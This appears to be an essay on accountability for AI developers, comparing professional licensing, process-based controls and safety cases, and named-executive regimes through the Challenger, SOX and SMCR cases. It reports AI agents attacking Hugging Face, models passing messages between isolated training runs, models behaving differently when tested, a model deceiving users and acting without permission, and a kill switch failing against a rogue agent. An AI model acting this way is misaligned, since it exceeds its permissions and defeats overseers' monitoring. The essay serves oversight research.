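A disciplinary tribunal can hear a complaint about a professional from a colleague or a member of the public, and can fine the professional or restrict, suspend or revoke their licence. Separately, an injured person can sue for malpractice, or professional negligence, and insurance often pays the damages. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions require such insurance. All 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights, and the researchers argue that AI carries the same risks.

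For the gravest AI risks, disciplinary tribunals matter more than courts. Choi explains that a negligence claim needs an actual injury, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. Similarly, if a safety lead carelessly approved a dangerous model that happened to hurt no one, a malpractice claim would fail, but a tribunal could still take away the lead's licence.

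Both need a standard to judge by, and AI safety has no settled one. The law offers a partial answer. Most people must take reasonable care, meaning what a prudent person would have done, and a whole industry can fall short of it. Courts usually hold doctors and lawyers to customary care, meaning the established practice of their field. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school can meet this standard even if most colleagues think the treatment wrong. Choi considers customary care arguably the better fit for AI while methods are changing fast, because it allows for disagreement but still rules out obviously unacceptable practices.

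In the short term, however, Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does no matter how careful the developer was. This is partly because society does not yet depend on AI services as it depends on doctors, so it loses less if the law discourages some of those services. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts move to the malpractice standard where experts cannot agree, and to reasonable care where they can. Sharma sees the field's immaturity as a reason to create the profession now, since doing so would force engineers to work out standards. She gives the example of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years of reviews, field tests and public comment.

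A few companies employ many of the people who know how to test the most capable AI models, so a standard of customary care could end up requiring only what those companies already do. If all of them released models after failed tests, a signer who did the same would have a good defence. A tribunal would have an independent standard to apply only if academics, government evaluators and outside auditors had a large say in setting it.

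### Why a refusal would stick

These parts matter most in combination, because they then let a developer refuse unethical work. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes the problem developers face without them. Society would be best off if every developer refused unethical work, but a developer who refuses alone may lose the job and change nothing, because the company can find a replacement. Adding an ethicist to the team does not help much, since the ethicist is also an employee and has the same problem.

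If a licence is compulsory, a company gains little by firing someone who refuses to sign, because the replacement must hold the same licence, follow the same code and risk the same penalty. The person fired keeps the licence and can work elsewhere, while someone who signs in breach of the code may lose the right to practise anywhere. Sharma compares this to a hospital, which cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Companies can currently abolish the job of an "ethical lead" whose advice they dislike. NiFhaolain and colleagues would add legal protection, so that dismissing an architect for a professional refusal could count as wrongful dismissal.

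How well this works depends on how uniformly professionals refuse. Suppose each licensed engineer, deciding independently, has only a 5% chance of agreeing to sign a doubtful release. A company that can ask 20 of them still has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting a signature. Since individual conscience is not enough, the code has to be so clear, and the tribunal so feared, that nearly everyone refuses the same release for the same reason.

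It would also help if a second signer had to read the first one's refusal and answer it in writing. Similarly, a new financial auditor normally has to question the previous one before taking on a client. But where the standard of care is vague, a company may well find a second engineer who honestly disagrees with the first, and no tribunal should punish the second engineer for signing. The lack of settled standards weakens the power to refuse as well as the malpractice claim. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure professionalising AI development would have the effect they want.

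### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA officials disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior manager told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Its senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so another vice-president signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

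Supporters of professional accountability read this as a case of managers overruling engineers who knew the danger. The engineers' objection had no legal force, and when one man refused to sign, the company had another man sign instead. If the launch had required the seal of an engineer who risked losing a licence, Lund would have had a reason to keep judging it as an engineer, and a good answer to the people asking him to stop.

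The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this reading in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of archival research. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after a shuttle flight in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the joint still had enough margin and cleared the next flight. The damage recurred, sometimes worse, and each time the people who knew the joint best, including Thiokol's engineers, judged the risk acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat as normal something it would once have taken as a warning.

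The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers asked for a temperature limit they had never asked for before. Their evidence that cold caused leaks was weak, because hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a warm day. In Vaughan's account, the managers who rejected the limit were following NASA's usual rules about evidence and were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

If Vaughan is right, a licence might have saved the crew on the last night but would have done little in the four years before it, when the engineers would have signed willingly. Engineers at an AI developer could similarly grow used to models that keep failing a test without doing harm. A profession's best protection is to have peers elsewhere, who have not grown used to the anomaly, help write the standard and judge the engineers' conduct. They can do this only if they hear about the anomaly. Sharma wants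 engineers to share safety information across companies, as people in aviation do, and Vaughan's history suggests that this duty may be as important as the right to refuse.

### The attempt to license software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license people who write software. The ACM opposed licensing the following year, calling it premature and doubting that it would make software better or more reliable. Other critics pointed out that companies build most software, whereas civil engineers often sell their services directly. But the computer scientist David Parnas (2002) argued in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* that the usual reasons for licensing applied to people who wrote software, because software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft, medical devices and buildings.

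A national exam followed in 2013. The Texas licensing board and three engineering bodies had helped to develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) counted only 81 candidates over five sittings and 19 registrations for April 2018, and withdrew the exam after April 2019. According to IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many good software engineers had the wrong background. In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) also blames weak enforcement, little interest outside Texas and generous exemptions within the state. Hadley sees little promise in licensing AI developers.

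Supporters can fairly reply that most software engineers did not need the licence to do their jobs. Few people will sit a hard exam for a credential they can do without, so low uptake is not evidence of whether a compulsory sign-off would make software safer. But legislators could have reserved safety-critical software work for licence holders and mostly chose not to, even as software spread through aircraft and hospitals. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether legislators would require a licence than about whether requiring one would improve safety, and it suggests they would be reluctant.

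Every Canadian province and territory reserves the title of software engineer, but NiFhaolain and colleagues report that regulators have struggled because the work overlaps with ordinary software development. A licence tied to a specific decision, such as approving a release, would avoid much of this difficulty because nobody would have to define who counts as an AI engineer.

David Evan Harris, a policy adviser, mentioned Sharma's proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) was not sure the proposal was feasible yet. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest beginning with government contracts, so that companies seeking them would be the first to need an architect.

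Sharma wants a federal board to issue the licences, and she takes seriously the charge that professions protect themselves. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and state medical boards are often too short-staffed to discipline bad doctors. She proposes funding the board properly, giving it as many non-practising members as practising ones, and having a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, handle enforcement.

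The scope of her licence is a bigger problem for AI developers. It would cover people who build commercial products but not those who do research, much as medical licensing leaves out scientists who study new treatments in a laboratory. It would therefore not have applied to the internal agents that broke into Hugging Face. To prevent such accidents, the licence would also have to cover decisions about training and internal use.

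### The invented release case under this model

In the invented case, the law would require a licensed person's signature before the release, and the safety lead would hold the licence. The product lead may be right that the three failed tests are faulty. The safety lead would have to take that possibility seriously, perhaps by asking someone outside the team to rerun the tests, and could sign if the evidence would satisfy a competent peer. If nine days were not enough to find out, the release would wait. The chief executive could complain about the delay but not order the safety lead to sign. Anyone else who considered signing would first have to address the safety lead's written reasons for refusing.

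If the lead signed and the model then caused harm, the lead would have to justify the decision to a tribunal, and possibly to a court. The lead should lose the licence for signing just to meet the launch date, but not for a careful judgement that turned out to be wrong. The company would remain liable too, since NiFhaolain and colleagues do not intend personal responsibility to excuse corporations. The product lead, who pushed for the release, would answer only to the company.

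## The case for process-based accountability

Supporters of process-based accountability argue that an AI developer should answer for a system of controls that catches mistakes no matter who makes them. They doubt that a conscientious signatory is enough to keep a developer safe, because even a careful safety lead gets tired, misreads a result or goes on holiday. People make mistakes in predictable ways, so safety should not depend on who is on duty.

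### Errors and the conditions that produce them

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted two ways of explaining mistakes in hospitals. Under the person approach, managers blame an accident on the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of a nurse, surgeon or other front-line worker, and respond with discipline and warnings. Under the system approach, people will err even in the best organisations, so managers should look for the conditions that make errors likely and build defences that stop them from doing harm.

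Reason pointed out that the best people sometimes make the worst mistakes, so a hospital can't eliminate errors by dismissing bad staff. The same circumstances also lead different people to make similar mistakes. If the hoses for oxygen and another gas have identical fittings, for example, some anaesthetist will eventually swap them. Giving each gas its own fitting protects patients whether or not the anaesthetist is careful.

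Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Some of the holes are active failures, such as a slip by a front-line worker. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses designers or managers created earlier that may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what looks like a latent condition. The company used to concentrate its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. A model in an unmonitored run could have done harm even if no engineer had made a mistake at the time.

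Several imperfect controls can be very safe together if they fail independently. If four controls each miss one dangerous action in ten, all four will miss the same action only once in 10,000. But suppose something like a stolen administrator's password defeats all four at once in 1% of cases. The combined failure rate then rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100.

*Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a review of accident research, reports that accidents have similar causes across industries. This is a reason for AI developers to borrow methods from older industries. But unlike the equipment in a hospital or refinery, a capable AI agent might search for weaknesses in the defences around it, so developers have less reason to assume that their controls will fail independently.

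### Accidents as failures of control

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control and considers even a chain of failures too simple an explanation of accidents. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a hierarchy in which each level sets limits on the level below and gets information back from it. Legislators constrain companies, executives constrain managers, and engineers constrain machines. Accidents happen when the necessary limits are missing or nobody enforces them.

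On this view, an accident can happen without any part breaking. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was that sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and software worked as designed, but the designers had not planned for how they would interact.

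OpenAI had a similar problem on a smaller scale, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Its models used an internal file repository to exchange requests and answers between training samples that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The repository worked as it should, but OpenAI made a mistake in letting supposedly isolated models share it.

Leveson also stresses that people act on a mental picture of what they control, which can be wrong. An executive who approves a training run relies on test reports. If the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, an honest executive who follows every rule may still approve a dangerous run. In its training guidelines, OpenAI therefore asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express.

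### The control cycle

An AI developer can turn these ideas into a cycle of eight steps, most of which OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in illustrates:

1. Name the hazard. Here, AI agents in training or testing might reach the internet and attack another organisation's computers.
2. Set a threshold in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already defined a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity, and on 7 August 2026 the company determined that its Astra model might have reached it.
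3. Attach controls to the threshold. OpenAI then required its strictest security for work on Astra and began monitoring all use of the model with tools.
4. Assign an owner to each control, who keeps it working and explains any failure.
5. Record evidence. The training guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of what agents did in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them later.
6. Escalate exceptions. At OpenAI, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams.
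7. Investigate failures without blame, to find out what made them possible.
8. Revise the controls and test them again. After an internal model had taken actions its developers did not want, OpenAI replayed some of the same situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

The threshold has to be set before the results are known, because people can judge it more fairly when they don't yet know whose launch it will delay. A threshold is little use if exceptions are easy to get. In 1985, after serious O-ring damage on a space shuttle flight, a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on further launches. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that he waived it for each later flight, and that more senior officials apparently did not know it existed. If every waiver had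 needed approval from a higher level, those officials would at least have heard about the damage.

OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts shows how a process can help people under pressure. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A tired engineer at 3 a.m. can therefore stop a model without having to prove that it is dangerous. Monitoring does require substantial extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models need to run.

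The rule is weaker at assigning responsibility, because an alert to three teams leaves it unclear which of them must act. OpenAI's later guidelines partly fix this by making the senior leader in charge of a training run responsible for responding to incidents.

Controls also need testing. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has since left the company, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In October 2026, three US government agencies recommended that developers check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that, under the guidance, training should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied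 with the level of risk.

### Investigation without blame

The cycle can correct only the problems that people report. An engineer who expects to be fired for leaving a network connection open has a reason to close it quietly, and the company never learns why the mistake was so easy to make. By contrast, international rules direct air accident investigators to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame or liability, as Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*.

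Supporters of this principle would still hold people to blame for some acts. Reason argues that people will report problems only in a "just culture", where everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. At an AI developer, misreading a confusing dashboard would normally be blameless, but switching off a monitor to meet a deadline would not. A company can protect the distinction by having one group investigate the causes and another decide on discipline.

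OpenAI introduced a similar reporting procedure in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases can take longer. The deadlines make it harder to shelve an embarrassing case, but they do not by themselves protect the employee who reports it.

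A company also has to decide what counts as an incident. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants developers to count any case in which a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This fits Reason's theory well, because a near miss can reveal the same hole as an accident and does much less harm.

Robinson doubts that procedures will be enough. He wants AI developers to have the layers of redundancy found in nuclear power plants and busy airports, but People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he also argued in *The Atlantic* for looking beyond specific rules to culture. Staff at a company that hurries from one launch to the next may not have time to fill in even an excellent reporting form.

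### Safety cases

A developer can accumulate controls and records without asking whether together they make a model safe. A safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that OpenAI's training guidelines call for, is meant to answer that question. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it must show that the system is safe enough for one particular use. The use matters because a model that is safe as a customer-service chatbot may not be safe as an agent with access to a company's network.

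Engineers usually start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until each rests on specific evidence, as Ryan and colleagues explain. Suppose a developer wants to show that a planned training run will not harm any outside computer system. A very small safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | The computers have no outside connection, and a capable attacker failed to break through the isolation | Network plans; 100 escape attempts by an earlier version of the model, all unsuccessful |
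| If the model did get out, staff would stop it before it did harm | A monitor would notice the escape, and staff would pause the run | Drills in which the monitor caught 97 of 100 staged escapes |

This format makes the argument easier to attack. For example, a hundred failed escape attempts don't rule out a 3% chance of success on each attempt, because a model with that chance would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, if the run involved 1,000 agents and each tried once, about 30 might escape. The new model may also be better at hacking than the earlier version.

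To support the second claim, the developer would need evidence that an agent could not do serious harm before staff respond, and the drills do not provide any. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm, so an agent could be active for an hour under those targets.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of argument that developers can use. The simplest is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The example above relies on control, meaning that safeguards would stop a dangerous model. A developer can also argue that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer can defer to the judgement of credible AI advisers. Inability is the easiest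 to test, but the argument stops working as models become more capable. OpenAI could no longer rely on it for cyberattacks once Astra appeared to have reached the Critical level.

Anthropic expects that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably infeasible. The aim is a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, describes a safety case for a real model. The case considered nine ways the model might cause harm, with a few pages of argument on each. Bowman's team had previously practised on hypothetical models, and working on a real one forced them to find out exactly what security the company had in place.

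OpenAI's training guidelines contain much of the material for a safety case. For example, they recommend that developers attack their own isolated test environments with versions of the model still in training. They also recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, since a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. As 卜 reports, developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went, such as into another model's training data, so that they can undo the effects. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases.

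Even so, thezvi doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A safety case also needs an argument that the practices together make the system safe.

### What a process can do that a profession cannot

An outsider can inspect a process much more easily than a professional's conscience. Apollo Research, one of the outside organisations assessing OpenAI, is examining four claims about whether the company's models might secretly work against it. According to thezvi, the claims are that training did not encourage such behaviour, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Writing the claims down shows how they depend on each other. If the fourth is false, there is little reason to believe the third, because models may have made attempts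 that nobody noticed.

A process can also stay in place after the people who designed it leave. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions a series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams, including its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff. When a licensed engineer leaves, the developer loses their judgement. A good safety case records the reasoning behind a limit, so a successor can see why the limit exists before deciding to relax it. The successor still needs enough expertise to understand that reasoning.

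The rules can bind people who don't belong to a profession. In the invented release case, a licence gives only the safety lead a duty to the public, while a release gate applies to the safety lead, the product lead and the chief executive. The gate can also cover research and internal use, which Sharma's proposed licence would mostly leave out.

The breadth of process-based accountability becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of a developer's work. No tribunal can remove an AI agent from a professional register, and Ryan and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm but cannot be morally answerable for it. A company can still limit the agent's access, record its actions and require a person to approve the riskier ones.

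### Can a process leave nobody answerable?

After an accident, every employee may be able to show that they followed the procedure. The committee relied on the test report, the testers used the approved tests, and the people who approved the tests have left. In that case, the process has made Thompson's problem of many hands worse, because each person has documents to prove that the fault lay elsewhere.

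Supporters reply that a process with this result is badly designed. Ryan and colleagues propose mapping responsibility in statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Each statement also specifies the type of responsibility, which can be task-based, causal, legal or moral. An AI developer might record that the head of security is responsible for the decision to reconnect a test system to the internet. The map can reveal tasks with no owner or two owners, and people with conflicting duties. Ryan and colleagues consider ordinary project charts too crude for this because they assign only broad tasks.

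They tried the method on a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The safety operator had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessments and its supervision of operators, but prosecutors did not charge the company. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) warns that the nearest human can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a system that other people designed. Recording duties in advance makes it harder to shift blame in this way and lets engineers show that they did their own part carefully.

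Holding the organisation responsible need not be lenient. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, for example, provides criminal penalties for organisational failures.

The reply works better for individual controls than for the system as a whole. If a company has 50 controls with 50 owners, each owner may be able to show that their own control worked, as the makers of the Mars lander's sensors could have. Someone also has to be responsible for whether the controls work together. Ryan and colleagues concede, too, that no one can document every decision that might affect safety.

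### Can the company just rewrite its rules?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, lists 12 developers whose safety policies contain provisions on accountability. All 12 policies also contain provisions for changing the policy itself, whereas a doctor cannot rewrite the medical code because it has become inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. OpenAI announced that its Preparedness Framework would change in the same August statement that reported that Astra may have reached the framework's highest threshold.

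However, revision is part of the control cycle, and a company that could never change its rules could not learn from accidents. OpenAI's August changes made its rules stricter by extending monitoring and tightening security. Supporters of process-based accountability can accept revisions with conditions. A company could publish the old and new versions with its reasons, have a body with no stake in the next launch approve the change, and apply the old rule to any model already in development. The last condition would stop a company from relaxing a threshold just after a model had crossed it.

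Law can also set a minimum that companies cannot lower. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows Californian and European rules, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework. But the risk procedures in OpenAI's framework apply to models released outside the company, and to internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. The company therefore has the most freedom in training and internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

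How well a self-imposed process holds up under commercial pressure is still uncertain. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission. This is evidence that test results can stop a launch, but it was not a very hard test of the process. The previous version was less than a month old, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a normal one because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be whether a company cancelled a model that customers badly wanted because of a danger they would never notice. The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's new safeguards looked genuine, but told Axios that their durability would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment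 is to verify.

### The invented release case under this model

Suppose the company's rules group the 40 tests by type of danger, and any failure in a group that covers severe harm blocks the release. The three failures then block the release automatically, so the safety lead does not have to win an argument to stop it. The product lead can apply for an exception. Rules written before anyone knew the results require the application to go to a reviewer from neither team, who examines and reruns the three tests.

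The reviewer might find that two of them wrongly counted harmless answers as dangerous, while the third had exposed a real weakness. The company would correct the two faulty tests and record its reasons. The owner of the weak safeguard would repair it, and testers would rerun all 40 tests in case the repair had broken something else. The executives would then decide using an updated safety case. If this took more than nine days, the launch would be late.

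If the model did harm after its release, the company would answer to its board and regulators. Investigators would ask why the safeguard failed and how two faulty tests got into the set. Employees would face discipline only for something blameworthy, such as hiding a result or bypassing the gate.

The same process could approve the release on the first day if the threshold were poorly chosen. The model passed 37 of 40 tests, or 92.5%, so a 90% threshold would allow its release even if all three failures concerned the same severe danger. Everyone would have followed the procedure, and the safety lead could object only by challenging the threshold itself.

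## The case for named executives who answer for the process

In the last version of the hypothetical release case, a dangerous model was released because the pass mark was badly chosen, even though everyone followed the procedure. Supporters of named-executive accountability would keep the procedure but make one senior person answer for whether it works, including whether the pass mark was well chosen.

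Supporters of making named executives accountable can accept that most accidents come from weak systems rather than careless people. But someone with a budget and authority has to build and repair those systems, and when a regulator fines a company, the shareholders pay rather than that person. The executive has to make sure that competent people run the safety tests and that someone acts on the results, but doesn't need to understand every test. British financial regulators, the US Congress and the British armed forces have each tried a version of this approach.

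### Senior managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", it wrote. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and to insurers by the end of 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

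The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which anyone taking one of the top jobs, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee, needs a regulator's approval. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the duties that person answers for. The firm also draws up a map of how it is managed, which makes it easier to see any duty that has no owner. Some duties, such as oversight of outsourcing, must go to a senior manager.

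Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control. When the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can penalise a manager by proving that the manager was responsible for that area at the time and did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but shifted the burden to the regulator before the regime began. Penalties include fines and bans from the industry.

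A case at the British bank TSB resembles an AI release. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed so badly that many could not use their accounts. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the supplier properly. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, so his fine did not replace the company's.

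### What the British regime has achieved

Such cases are rare. Between January 2016 and its 2020 evaluation, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and 16 investigations were still open at the time of the evaluation. The cases that had led to enforcement mostly concerned breaches of older rules. Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, across about 7,850 senior manager posts, or roughly one notice a year for every 2,200 posts. Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have avoided formal discipline so that they would have nothing to report. The PRA called the number modest but could not say what the right number would be.

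The regime seems to matter more in everyday supervision. When the PRA finds a serious risk at a bank, it increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with it. About 70% of its supervisors reported that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

The firms were even more positive. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered fewer than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms. The bigger weakness is that firms were answering their own regulator, as the PRA acknowledged. The PRA also cited a separate survey of bank staff, in which the share who believed their leaders took responsibility rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the staff were not reporting to the PRA, but the mix of firms changed over time and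 there was no comparison group. The PRA also could not show that the regime had led firms to cut more bonuses after things went wrong.

In July 2025, the government and both regulators proposed to simplify the regime, and they settled the first reforms in April 2026. Most of the rule changes in the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) took effect that month. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes further changes to halve the regime's burden on firms, but these still need an act of Parliament.

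The largest cut would be to the certification part of the regime, which covers staff below the senior managers. Firms must check every year that these staff are fit for their jobs, and large firms complained of thousands of assessments that added little. The government would remove this requirement from the law and let the regulators write a lighter one. Firms could also appoint some senior managers without waiting for approval, but those managers would keep the same duties.

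Many of the 58 people and organisations that responded to the government pay for the regime, so their complaints about its cost are unsurprising. But after ten years, the government still wants to keep personal accountability at the top, while easing the paperwork requirements below that level. An AI developer copying the regime would do well to name a handful of executives rather than every engineer who can affect a model.

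### Signed accounts in the United States

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. With each quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States must now sign a statement that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the controls behind the figures, and confirm that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by the people who run the controls.

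An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the act was wilful. The words "to their knowledge" protect an honest executive whom subordinates deceived. But the executive has also vouched for the system meant to catch such deception, so ignorance is a weaker excuse.

A separate section of the Act requires a yearly test of the controls over financial reporting. Managers work out where a serious error could enter the accounts, identify the controls that should catch it and test them. Suppose one employee can both add a supplier to the payment system and approve payments to it. If this leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error would go unnoticed, the company has a "material weakness" and cannot call its controls effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on the controls. Many chief executives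 also ask the managers below them to sign internal certificates, and rely on dozens of these when signing their own.

Studies disagree about whether investors responded to the signatures alone. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to certify their accounts under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no sign that investors reacted to whether a company certified. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) looked only at banks and found that share prices rose on certification, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. AI developers are also hard to judge from outside, so the second result is more relevant to them. But share prices reflect what investors believed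 and don't measure whether executives became more careful.

In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a whole. Financial reporting appeared to have improved, but the evidence that the Act was the cause was weak, partly because so much else changed at the same time. The direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies. That burden would matter less for AI, where the rules would cover a few very large companies.

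Accountants also have a detailed rulebook that defines what the signature means. An AI executive who certified that a model was "safe" would be signing a much vaguer claim. A certificate would be easier to check if it stated that the company had run specified tests and had resolved every failure or explained it in writing.

### Duty holders in the British military

The British armed forces introduced duty holders after the Nimrod Review of 2009, an inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft. A duty holder is a named officer who is personally responsible for the risk to life from a particular activity, such as flying one type of helicopter. Duty holders serve at three levels, from the commander closest to the flying up to the head of the service.

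Each duty holder must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the burden of any further step would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Suppose a commander discovers cracks in a helicopter's rotor and lacks the money to replace it. The commander can restrict or stop the flying, or pass the risk to the next duty holder, who has a larger budget. That officer then has to find the money, accept the risk personally or stop the flights. A duty holder who receives a risk must decide what to do about it, whereas an executive at an ordinary company can leave a safety warning unread.

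Unlike the arrangements in finance, the duty holder role has no special scale of fines. It works mainly by matching responsibility to the power to act. There is little evidence of its effects. The Ministry of Defence has extended duty holding beyond aviation to other dangerous activities, so the ministry presumably considers it useful. But fatal military accidents are too rare, and flying changes too much from one decade to the next, for the accident record to show whether it works.

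### Signatures and named officers in AI bills

California came close to requiring signatures from AI executives in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for making sure that staff followed the company's safety protocol. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general.

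The signing officer would have had to describe how they verified compliance, including what material they read, what testing supported the statement and which outsiders they relied on. An investigator could then have told whether the officer had read the failed test results or only a one-page summary. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, required the signature under penalty of perjury, but the final bill dropped those words. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to the signatures.

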